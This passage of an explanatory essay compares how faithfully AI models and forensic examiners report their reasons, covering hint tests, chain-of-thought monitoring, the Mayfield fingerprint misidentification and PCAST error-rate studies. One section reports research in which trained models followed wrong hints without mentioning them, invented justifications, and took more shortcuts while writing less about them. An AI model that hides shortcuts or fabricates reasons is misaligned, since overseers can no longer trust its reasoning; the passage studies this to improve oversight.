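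Suppose the loan model gives the following probabilities of refusal, depending on what it can see about the applicant.

| Facts the model sees | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Debts, late payments and new job | 90% |
| Debts only | 60% |
| New job only | 30% |
| Debts and late payments | 65% |
| Late payments and new job | 85% |

One explanation attributes the refusal to the debts and another to the new job. The debts score higher on sufficiency, because on their own they bring the probability of refusal to 60%, compared with 30% for the new job alone. The new job scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability from 90% to 65%, while removing the debts lowers it only to 85%. Neither measure is wrong. They disagree because a new job matters mostly in combination with late payments in this model, and only comprehensiveness tests the new job with the late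 payments present.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to choices about which comparisons to make, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle these choices, so people who choose a measure have to justify it by what the explanation is for, the rules that govern it and the values at stake. Their case study is a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices, which ranks possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons they list. Shanklin and colleagues found that the setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open.

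In the loan example, the choice of measure can depend on the explanation's purpose. If the notice should tell the applicant what to change, comprehensiveness is closer to what is needed, because paying off the debts would barely help. If an auditor wants to know whether the stated reason would have been enough by itself, sufficiency is the better choice. Both measures delete facts, though, so the bank must still decide what to put in their place, such as an average applicant's debts or a blank field.

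The right test of a written explanation depends on the question being asked. An overseer who wants to know how a model will treat the next hundred applicants should look at how well the explanation predicts its decisions on similar applicants. A regulator who worries about postcodes needs a test that changes the postcode and checks whether the explanation mentions it, since an explanation could predict most decisions well without revealing that the postcode mattered. For the regulator, an average over all applicants is a poor summary, because the harm falls on the people whose decisions depended on the postcode.

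Some disagreement comes from poor measurement. When methods of scoring the same traces disagree about whether a model acknowledged a hint, as in Young's study, at least one may be scoring them incorrectly. Better judges could fix that, but they wouldn't show whether acknowledging a hint is the right thing to measure. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single form of explanation or measure is enough for every task.

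### How training can damage the evidence

A test result describes a model at one stage of its training, and later training can change that result considerably. Anthropic gave a model wrong hints and rewarded it for following them, which it learned to do on more than 99% of the prompts. In more than half of the test settings, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and it often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right. This happened even though the researchers did not penalise it for mentioning the hint.

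Training that discourages signs of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less reliable, because the model may write about its shortcuts less instead of taking fewer of them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning over the course of a training run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

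If the signs in the solutions roughly reflect the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Suspicious terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

The change made a clean trace, meaning one that mentions no shortcut, much weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Suppose the model used a shortcut in 10% of solutions at the start and 12.6% at the end, and never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken. The chance that a clean trace concealed a shortcut would rise from 1.2% to 5.0%. A reader would have no way to notice the increase, because a clean trace looks the same at both stages.

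Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Training can also make explanations more faithful, but gains on one test may not carry over to others. When Anthropic trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that raised scores by 35 percentage points on hint tests but only two on more general questions. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their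 behaviour, and also improved on hint tests they hadn't been trained on. Training the models to write explanations of their behaviour gave mixed results.

### What an incomplete explanation is still worth

Critics of hint tests can accept all of these results and still argue that unfaithful explanations can be useful. An explanation that leaves out one cause may accurately describe several others. The loan model's explanation might omit the postcode and still help the officer predict how the model will treat most applicants. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped predict the behaviour of every model they tested, though some of those explanations were misleading.

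Hint tests may also understate how often reasoning is faithful, because a model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two earlier studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A model that had to carry out a long series of steps against its instructions might need to write out a plan, which an overseer could read. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require a reasoning trace. It found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, but a hint is just as easy to copy when the question is hard.

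An admission can be useful even if it is rare. At Claude's 25% rate, the lack of an admission was very little evidence of anything, but a trace in which Claude did admit to using unauthorized information would still have given an overseer a good reason to investigate. Overseers also usually see a model's behaviour more than once. If a model mentions a bad reason 25% of the time and its omissions are independent, there is a 94% chance that it will mention the reason at least once in ten uses. At the end of Google's training run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

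The argument is strongest for models that have no incentive to hide anything. In a study of DeepSeek-R1 that Young cites, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An overseer could accept that pattern, because the omissions mostly concern harmless hints. But Anthropic's rewarded model followed harmful hints and almost never mentioned them. If a model mentions a hint in 2% of the cases where it uses one, the chance of at least one mention in ten uses is only 18%, and lower if the model consistently omits the same reason. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport, and they leave open how far their results apply to models that have one. A model that recognises a test could also behave differently in ordinary use.

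Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that overseers evaluate a model's explanation as an argument, without assuming that it describes how the model decided. This suggestion fits the earlier example of Euclid's method, but it fits less well with their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. An overseer can safely act on a correct calculation, whatever its origin. Faithfulness matters when overseers rely on the explanation for something they can't check in the text, such as whether the postcode affected the decision.

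To check whether the postcode affects a decision, the bank can run the same application through the model with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes. This is a better test than asking for an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' agent ran similar tests by changing prompts, for about one or two dollars per investigation. The test only works if someone thinks to try the postcode, so even an incomplete explanation can help by suggesting what to change.

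## Whether forensic examiners can report how they decide

A court can't rerun a forensic examiner's decision with one fact changed, as a bank can with a loan model, so it asks the examiner for reasons. In *The Legal and Scientific Challenge of Black Box Expertise*, Searston and Chin (2019) doubt that examiners know their own reasons well enough to give them. An examiner can also describe real similarities honestly and still be wrong about what they prove.

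### Hairs that matched under the microscope

For decades, FBI examiners used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects. According to *Hair analysis is a flawed forensic technique, study says* (2016), an examiner can describe a hair by more than 20 characteristics, but many of them are subjective, and the same examiner may describe the same hair differently on a second look. Nobody has a database of how common each characteristic is, so examiners could point out shared features to a jury but had no data for calculating a likelihood ratio.

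Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, used mitochondrial DNA to check such matches in hairs that the FBI Laboratory had received between 1996 and 2000. Examiners had matched 80 hairs under the microscope, and DNA showed that nine of these (11%) came from someone else. The true share may be higher, because relatives on the mother's side have the same mitochondrial DNA, as do some unrelated people. Houck and Budowle still considered microscopic comparison useful, especially in combination with DNA analysis.

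A slide presentation on the National Academies website defends the examiners by comparing hairs to blood types. Two people can both have type A blood, and typing a blood sample as A is correct even if DNA later shows that it came from only one of them. Hairs from different people can likewise look alike. This is a fair defence of an examiner's description of two hairs as similar, but the similarity doesn't establish whose hair it was, which is what a jury needs to know.

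The presentation also lists a 1974 study that found only nine matches among 366,630 pairs of hairs. An FBI sample of just 170 examinations contained nine false matches. The comparison is rough, since one examination can involve many hairs, but the 1974 figure was clearly a poor guide to casework.

In court, many examiners went well beyond describing the hairs. In April 2015, the FBI and the Justice Department, together with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), announced the first results of a review of old cases. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that examiners had testified against the defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed by then, and had made erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). Courts had sentenced at least 35 of these defendants to death, and the review found errors in 33 of those cases. The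 errors concerned how much a match proved, according to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*.

The 96% refers to errors in testimony, not wrong matches. Reviewers read transcripts, which can't show whose hair it was, and many of the hairs may have come from the defendants. But jurors who heard an overstatement had no way to correct it, so they could easily be more confident than even a correct match justified. A second opinion from the same laboratory might not have helped, since 26 of 28 examiners had made errors in testimony or written reports, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015).

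### The fingerprint on the bag

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations and sent images of fingerprints to the FBI. The *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, from a 2006 report by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes what followed.

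An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features on one of the prints from the bag, and a computer searched for similar prints in databases covering more than 47 million people. The search of criminal records returned 20 candidates. Green decided that the fourth, a left index finger, had made the print. He did not yet know that the finger belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer.

Examiners look for places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and compare their positions and the number of ridges between them. Green charted 15 such features that seemed to match. But the upper left part of the print had clear details that matched nothing in Mayfield's known prints. Under FBI rules, a single difference rules out a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. Green attributed this area to a second touch, by another part of Mayfield's finger or by another person.

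A retired examiner with 35 years of experience verified the match, already knowing Green's conclusion. Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, accepted the explanation, though he later said the upper left area had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time for a full comparison.

On 13 April, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had done their own comparison of the prints and reached a negative result. The FBI Laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" and sent Wieners to Madrid. He brought new charts showing details as small as pores and dots between the ridges, and he had an explanation for each difference the Spanish examiners raised. An FBI official at the meeting wrote the next day that the Spanish staff "seemed satisfied". Two Spanish participants later said that Wieners' thoroughness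 had impressed them, but that they had agreed only to look again.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, an independent court-appointed expert testified that the print was Mayfield's and cited 16 matching features. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Daoud's finger also accounted for the upper left area without assuming a second touch. The FBI withdrew its identification five days later. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologised to him and his family, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General noted in a later review.

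### What the reviews blamed

The FBI first convened a panel of seven fingerprint experts. Several blamed Green for not analysing the print fully before the computer search. They also blamed the pressure of a famous case and the later examiners' knowledge of Green's conclusion.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, prepared with more time and evidence, identified the unusual similarity of the two men's prints as a major cause. Ten of the 15 features that Green had charted were real, and other FBI examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud. The computer search made such a coincidence more likely, because it picks out the most similar prints from millions, whether or not the right person is in the database.

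The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General concluded that Green had read them into blurred parts of the print after seeing features in the same places on Mayfield's. In support of this, none of the five was among the seven features Green had originally marked for the computer. After he saw Mayfield's print, he also changed the type or position of five of those seven, and each change made the feature fit Mayfield's print better. Four of the five he changed had been right originally.

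None of the tiny details matched Daoud's prints either. Wieners had called one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots appeared in only one of Mayfield's known prints and were missing from another he gave the same day.

Green attributed some differences in the distances between features to the finger slipping or twisting. But one distance was longer on the bag than in Mayfield's print, and another in the same general direction was shorter. The Inspector General's consultants said slipping or twisting could not adequately explain this. The Inspector General called the explanations "individually plausible" but thought the match needed too many of them. If a match depends on five independent explanations, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%.

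The two reviews disagreed about the verification. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that knowing Green's conclusion had biased the official verifier, partly because the court's expert had no colleague to please and made the same mistake. But the court's expert also knew what the FBI had concluded, which weakens this argument. He later recalled in a talk that after he found eight matching features, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Four examiners agreed on Mayfield, but at least three of them knew the earlier conclusion before they began, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent matches would have been.

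The Inspector General found no evidence that pressure caused the original error. The examiners later learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, and the Inspector General thought this probably made them less willing to reconsider.

The investigators also could not tell whether the examiners had relied on these explanations in March. FBI rules did not require examiners to record differences, and Green remembered most of them only vaguely. He and Wieners might have worked out some of the explanations afterwards.

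### Expertise that hides its own workings

Searston and Chin's argument implies that even an honest examiner who answered straight away might not give the real reasons for a decision. Comparing fingerprints relies largely on recognition, which becomes automatic with practice. Similarly, the answer to 3 times 4 simply comes to mind for most adults, while someone new to the problem has to work through steps and may be able to report some of them.

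Experienced examiners show similar signs of automatic recognition. They can distinguish prints even when they have very little time to pick out details. They can also tell that prints from two different fingers belong to the same person, although the features differ. If an examiner recognises a match from its overall look, a list of matching ridge endings may be weak evidence of how the examiner decided.

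Two findings about fingerprint examiners support this view. When examiners look at the same print on different occasions, the features they mark vary considerably. Yet when they judge the same pair of prints twice, they reach the same conclusion about 89% of the time. Searston and Chin infer that examiners don't need to mark features consistently to compare prints accurately.

The 89% measures consistency, though, and an examiner can repeat a mistake. Separate studies measure error rates, and examiners do much better than novices. The two findings also come from different studies, so they don't show that the same examiners reached the same conclusions from different features. Even if the same examiners had done so, each set of features might have been the real reason at the time. A clear print can contain more features than an examiner needs, just as a loan file can contain several good reasons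 for refusal.

Searston and Chin also cite an experiment in which researchers showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, an effect called choice blindness, and many gave elaborate reasons for a choice they had never made.

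Those reasons can't have produced the choice. The participants were much like a language model given an answer and asked to justify it, except that they thought they were reporting their own reasons. But the experiment only shows that people can invent reasons without realising it, and provides little evidence of how often they do so when nobody has tricked them. The participants also had no special training and were making a trivial choice with no right answer. An examiner who had spent hours on a fingerprint might well notice a swap.

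*Thinking forensics* (Edmond, Towler and colleagues, 2017) describes a more relevant experiment, in which five experienced examiners unknowingly re-examined prints that they had matched in earlier casework, this time with information suggesting that the prints did not match. Four no longer called them a match. The prints had not changed, so an explanation that mentioned only their features would probably have left out part of the reason for the new decision. An experiment with five examiners can't show how common this is.

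There is less evidence that examiners also lose insight as they gain experience. Searston and Chin point to chess players and doctors, who come to rely on memories of similar cases as they become more expert. That makes the claim plausible, but a direct test would compare how accurately experts and novices describe their own reasons.

### Twenty similarities without notes

In *Bennett v Police*, a South Australian case from 2005, a fingerprint examiner testified that a print from the crime and the defendant's print were "identical", by which he meant that the same person, and no one else, had made both. Under cross-examination he said he had found more than 20 similarities but had taken no notes of them.

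Bennett appealed, arguing that the examiner had not revealed the basis of his opinion. The Chief Justice rejected the appeal, holding that the examiner did not have to provide a photograph of Bennett's print and that the magistrate had been "fully informed" of the examiner's reasoning. Searston and Chin think both sides wrongly assumed that photographs and points of comparison would have revealed how the examiner decided.

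Counting similarities is a method only if there are rules for what counts as a similarity, how many are enough and how to treat differences, even though "more than 20 similarities" sounds like the result of a measurement. The Bennett examiner could not say how many similarities make a match. Examiners would also need research on how often prints from different people share that many, and the Inspector General found no systematic study of this for the ten features that Mayfield's and Daoud's prints had in common.

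The Madrid case shows that a count of matching features can mislead. Green charted 15 matching features for Mayfield and the court's expert found 16, while the Spanish police correctly identified Daoud with 14. The wrong man had the higher count, though the totals come from different examiners, who may have counted differently. At the time, the FBI Laboratory required a supervisor's written approval for matches based on fewer than 12 features. Five of Green's 15 features did not exist, and without them his match would have needed that approval.

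### What written reasons are good for

A court can reasonably ask for written reasons even if they don't record how the examiner thought. Green's chart made specific claims about two fingerprints, for example that a ridge ended at a certain point in both. Another examiner could check each claim without knowing whether it had influenced Green, just as a reader could check the steps of Euclid's method in the earlier example.

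The charts were very useful to the investigators, who compared them feature by feature with the charts that other examiners had made for Daoud. The FBI's panel had far less to work with. Its members could not take the images away from their two-day meeting, and most of their criticisms did not identify particular features. In Bennett, a list of the 20 similarities might have revealed nothing about the examiner's mind, as Searston and Chin say, but another examiner could have looked for them and reported any that weren't there.

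Checking was much easier for the investigators because they had Daoud's prints, which showed which features were real. Examiners in March 2004 did not have those prints, but they could still have found that the dots were missing from another of Mayfield's prints, or noticed that the distances differed in ways that slipping couldn't explain. For that, they needed a record of the evidence against the match as well as for it. Green's chart listed only similarities, which may help explain why it persuaded people more than it helped them find the error.

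Written reasons might also deter carelessness, since an examiner who has to list features for a colleague to check may look more closely, but the Madrid case provides little evidence for this. The official verifier left no written account of his reasoning, because the rules did not require one, and he declined to speak to the investigators. They found no sign that he had been hasty, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. Green made detailed charts, but they did not lead him to discover his mistake.

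Lawyers also need something specific to ask about. Bennett's lawyer could hardly challenge a similarity that nobody had written down. In *R v Nguyen*, a Queensland case from 2018, the defence lawyer knew more about fingerprint research and asked better questions. The examiner acknowledged that fingerprint comparisons had gone badly wrong in other cases, and that he knew two or three colleagues had already identified the accused. These answers gave the court facts relevant to how much weight the match deserved, though they didn't explain how he had recognised it. The judge admitted the evidence anyway, noting that Queensland courts routinely hear fingerprint evidence.

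The timing of a record affects what it can prove. Edmond and colleagues advise examiners to document their procedures and conclusions as they work, because memory is unreliable. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners also record the features they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's. A reviewer can then see which features an examiner noticed only after seeing the suspect's print, even if the examiner has forgotten this or never realised it. In Green's case, the closest thing to such a record was the seven features he had marked only because the computer search required them.

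## Measuring accuracy without relying on explanations

A court can weigh a fingerprint match without knowing how the examiner recognised it, as long as someone has measured how often examiners' matches are right. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), sets out how to measure this. It covers methods that compare a crime-scene sample, such as a fingerprint, bullet or bite mark, with a sample from a known source.

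One of its examples shows why jurors need such measurements. Suppose an expert testifies that one stretch of a particular gene is exactly 174 nucleotides long in both the DNA from the scene and the suspect's DNA. The testimony would be true, precise, easy to follow and impressive, but its likelihood ratio would be only about 1.001, because more than 99.9% of people have a fragment of that length. Some courts had reasoned that feature comparisons do no harm because jurors can see the shared features for themselves. PCAST rejected this because jurors can't tell how often patterns from different sources agree just by seeing that two patterns do.

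### Two kinds of validity

Foundational validity means studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result when testing the same samples again, and reproducible if different examiners get the same result on those samples. Validity as applied means the examiner reliably applied the method in the particular case. PCAST matched the two terms to the requirement in the US Federal Rules of Evidence that expert testimony come from reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts.

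PCAST considers fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, yet the FBI still matched the Madrid print to the wrong man. PCAST wants examiners to show validity as applied by reporting their own test results, disclosing whether they recorded a print's features before seeing the suspect's, and checking that the print is similar in quality to those in the studies. But following these practices in one case can't make up for a lack of testing of the method itself.

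Researchers can test each step of an objective method, such as DNA analysis of a sample from one person, because the laboratory's rules define the steps. When examiners compare fingerprints or bullets, they use their own judgment to choose which features to use and decide how much similarity is enough. PCAST therefore treated the method as a "black box" in the examiner's head. Nobody can check the steps inside it, so researchers have to give examiners problems with known answers and count the mistakes.

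A written standard doesn't necessarily reveal how an examiner reached a decision. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) lets examiners declare a match when marks are in "sufficient agreement", and defines agreement as sufficient when it is a practical impossibility that another tool made the marks. PCAST told the FBI Laboratory that this looked circular. The laboratory replied by defining practical impossibility in terms of sufficient agreement, which was still circular. An examiner could cite this standard equally well for a right match and a wrong one.

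Casework can't supply the error rate either, because examiners seldom learn whether their matches were right. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the FBI made one error in every 11 million cases, based on one known mistake among 11 million identifications. That figure is valid only if every mistake was discovered.

### How a black-box study works

The National Institute of Justice explains that in a black-box study, researchers check whether examiners' answers are right and ignore the reasoning behind them. The FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published the first large black-box study of fingerprint examiners in 2011. Newer studies have followed, but it still illustrates the design well.

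The researchers assembled 744 pairs of fingerprints, each with a latent print (the often smudged or partial kind that examiners recover from objects) and a clear print from a known finger. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. For each of those 224, the researchers searched an FBI database and chose one of the closest results, so that the pairs would have the coincidental similarities that a real search turns up. Random pairs would have been easier to tell apart, which would probably have lowered the error rate.

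Each of 169 examiners then judged about 100 pairs as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. Six of their 3,628 conclusive answers on pairs from different fingers were false identifications, a rate of 1 in 604. False exclusions were much more common, occurring in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger.

About seven months later, 75 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again. They made no false identifications this time, including in the four cases where an examiner saw a pair they had falsely identified before. About 30% of the false exclusions recurred.

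PCAST also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee such studies. The FBI study did not meet this condition, because the FBI was studying its own field. PCAST wanted researchers to decide on their analysis in advance as well, and a study by the Miami-Dade police laboratory shows why this matters. Examiners there made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive answers, or 1 in 24. The researchers thought that 35 of these might be clerical errors, and leaving them out would cut the rate to 1 in 137. PCAST kept them in, because removing errors after seeing the results is a bad way to measure how often they occur. A clerical error in a real case can also implicate the wrong person.

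### How high the true error rate could be

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a method makes no errors. PCAST recommends giving juries the upper 95% confidence bound, roughly the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the results.

Suppose examiners make no errors in 300 independent trials. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

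(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A method that errs 1% of the time would still get through 300 trials without a mistake about one time in twenty. When a method makes no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its error rate, which is 3% for 100 trials. With fewer trials the bound is much higher, and its exact value is 26% after ten correct answers and 53% after four.

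The table gives the error rates from the three black-box studies that PCAST considered properly designed.

| Study | Estimated false-positive rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI and Noblis (2011) | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade (2014) | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Cartridge cases, Ames Laboratory (2014) | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

On this evidence, PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, but with a false-positive rate that is probably much higher than jurors expect. Mock jurors in one experiment guessed 1 in 5.5 million. PCAST found that firearms comparison did not meet that standard, because a single study can't show that its results are reproducible.

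PCAST found no properly designed black-box study of bite marks, and the existing studies found very high error rates. In one from 2010, researchers used a machine to bite live pigs with copies of people's teeth. When the true biter's teeth were not among the choices, board-certified examiners still matched the bite to someone else's teeth 17% of the time. Examiners don't consistently agree even on whether an injury is a human bite. PCAST advised against spending much on trying to make the method valid.

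These rates limit how much a reported match should raise a juror's confidence. The likelihood ratio of a match is the share of same-source pairs that examiners match, divided by the false-positive rate, which is the share of different-source pairs that they match. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1 divided by the false-positive rate. Using the upper bounds on that rate for fingerprints, the ratio is at most 306 in the FBI study and 18 in the Miami-Dade study. A juror who starts at even odds could reach 99.7% confidence with a ratio of 306, but only 95% with a ratio of 18. If the police found the suspect through a database search and have little other evidence, the prior odds may be far lower. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, even a ratio of 306 raises confidence to only 23%.

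The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that having a second examiner check the first would multiply their error rates. Two examiners who each err once in 604 cases would then both err about once in 365,000. PCAST replied that this holds only if their errors are independent, and a pair of prints that misleads one examiner may well mislead another. The 2011 results are fairly encouraging, because five of the six false identifications involved pairs that a large majority of examiners correctly excluded. A second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught most of these errors, though this is a prediction rather than a measured error rate.

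### Newer studies of fingerprints and firearms

The 2011 error rate may not hold for today's searches. According to the draft instructions for Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), the original study drew on a database of 580 million fingers, while the FBI's current system holds 1.28 billion. Searching more fingers is likely to turn up more similar prints from the wrong people, which would make the comparisons harder. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) presents the results of the new study, which used prints found by searching the current system. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that 156 examiners were each to judge 100 pairs.

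Firearms examiners have also taken part in several large studies since PCAST's report. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021), from the Ames Laboratory and the FBI, had 173 volunteers make 8,640 comparisons to measure accuracy, and thousands more to measure repeatability and reproducibility. The false-positive rate was 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. False negatives were more common, at 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 examiners and also found that their conclusive answers were rarely wrong.

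A later study, in which 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons, used damaged bullets as well as good ones. *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), by the Bullet Black Box Working Group of examiners and researchers, discusses the results. Bullets from one pistol, an older Glock 17, led to far more inconclusive answers than bullets from guns with conventional rifling, the spiral grooves inside a barrel. Including more Glocks could therefore have changed the overall rate considerably. The group warns that quoting any single rate from the study is likely to mislead.

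These studies seem to give firearms comparison the repeated testing that PCAST found missing in 2016. How much the low error rates mean depends largely on what examiners did when they were unsure.

### What to do with inconclusive answers

Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets, each pair from two different guns. They give 10 false matches, 490 exclusions and 500 inconclusive answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
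|---|---|---|
| Count them, but not as errors | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Leave them out | 10 / 500 | 2% |
| Count them as errors | 510 / 1,000 | 51% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 1% is the chance that an innocent gun owner's bullets will produce a false match. The 2% is the chance of a false match when the examiner gives a definite answer. PCAST prefers this figure because the evidence against a defendant is usually a definite answer. It gave the hypothetical example of a method that produced 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Reporting a 1% error rate for that method would be very misleading, since every definite answer was wrong.

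The 51% is the chance that the examiner will fail to clear the innocent owner. It shows that the method does little to help people it ought to exclude, but it would be wrong to tell a jury that half of all matches are false.

Forensic scientists have argued about whether an inconclusive answer can be an error. AFTE historically held that it can't, because the examiner makes no claim about the source. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark (*Rifling Through the Evidence*, 2026) that a student who wrote "inconclusive" on an exam would not get credit for a right answer. Both positions are reasonable, because some bullets carry too little information for anyone to decide, but an examiner can also answer "inconclusive" to avoid a difficult decision.

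A juror doesn't need to settle this argument to use the results. Suppose the examiners in the example also compare 1,000 pairs from the same gun and report 700 matches, 20 exclusions and 280 inconclusive answers. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 70% divided by 1%, or 70. An inconclusive answer has a ratio of 28% divided by 50%, or 0.56, which makes it weak evidence that the bullets came from different guns. Guyll and colleagues also found that inconclusive answers were more common for cartridge cases from different guns. A prosecutor who presents an inconclusive answer as neutral leaves out something that helps the defendant.

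### Testing one examiner

An average error rate can hide large differences between people. If 95 of 100 examiners never declare a false match and the other five do so for 20% of different-source pairs, the average is 1%. A defendant whose case goes to one of those five faces a much greater risk of a false match. The Bullet Black Box Working Group reports that a few participants made a disproportionate share of the errors, as in other studies.

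Proficiency tests are supposed to find such examiners. Accredited laboratories must use these tests, and examiners often cite their results in court. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines the firearms tests sold by Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major provider. A typical test asks whether each of four bullets or cartridge cases came from a particular gun. Error rates are usually 1% or less, but CTS designs the tests to be fairly easy for a competent examiner, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Even on a hard test, a perfect score on four items would be weak evidence of an examiner's true error rate, given the 53% bound above.

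One CTS test in 2023 turned out to be hard. None of its four bullets came from the gun in question. One was obviously different because it came from a gun with another type of rifling, and 98% of examiners excluded it. For the other three, 280 examiners gave 161 false matches, 272 correct exclusions and 407 inconclusive answers. The error rate for these three is 19% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 37% if they are left out, and 68% if they count as errors. CTS marked inconclusive answers as correct because they were the most common, so an examiner could have passed without reaching a conclusion on any of the three difficult bullets.

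An AFTE committee ruled out swapped samples and asked some of the examiners what had gone wrong. Some had assumed that a test must contain a match. One believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, and so gave the nearest definite one. Others had treated a lack of disagreement between the marks as agreement. Scurich and Albright put more of the blame on the test. One laboratory bought two kits and found the bullets well marked in one and poorly marked in the other, although the same guns had fired them. Examiners who gave different answers may therefore have had different evidence.

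Neither the 19% nor the usual 1% can be taken as the error rate in casework, because nobody has shown that either kind of test is as difficult as real cases. But the 19% does show that examiners can do well on a long run of easy tests and still make many mistakes on hard ones. Scurich and Albright recommend items of varied difficulty and a confidence rating for every answer. Testers could use the ratings to measure how well an examiner discriminates separately from how cautious the examiner is, as d′ and c do in the AI experiments.

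### Blind tests in Houston

People who know that they are taking a test may work differently, so PCAST recommended hiding test items in ordinary casework. The Houston Forensic Science Center has done this with firearms since December 2015. Staff from a separate quality division fire guns, package the bullets and cartridge cases like police evidence, and submit them as mock cases, about one a month since 2018. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 cases. The table gives the comparisons whose correct answer was "same gun" or "different guns".

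| | Match | Exclusion | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386) | 267 (69%) | 0 | 119 (31%) |
| Different guns (143) | 0 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) |

Examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, but they gave only 37 definite answers on items from different guns. With no errors in 37 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-match rate is 7.8%. The true uncertainty is larger because the same bullet could appear in several comparisons, so the comparisons were not fully independent.

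The share of inconclusive answers is high partly because the laboratory chose difficult items to find the limits of its methods. Bullets, which carry fewer useful marks than cartridge cases, produced inconclusive answers 62% of the time. A second examiner also checked every conclusion, normally knowing the first examiner's answer, so the results describe the laboratory's whole procedure and don't show how accurate each examiner would be alone.

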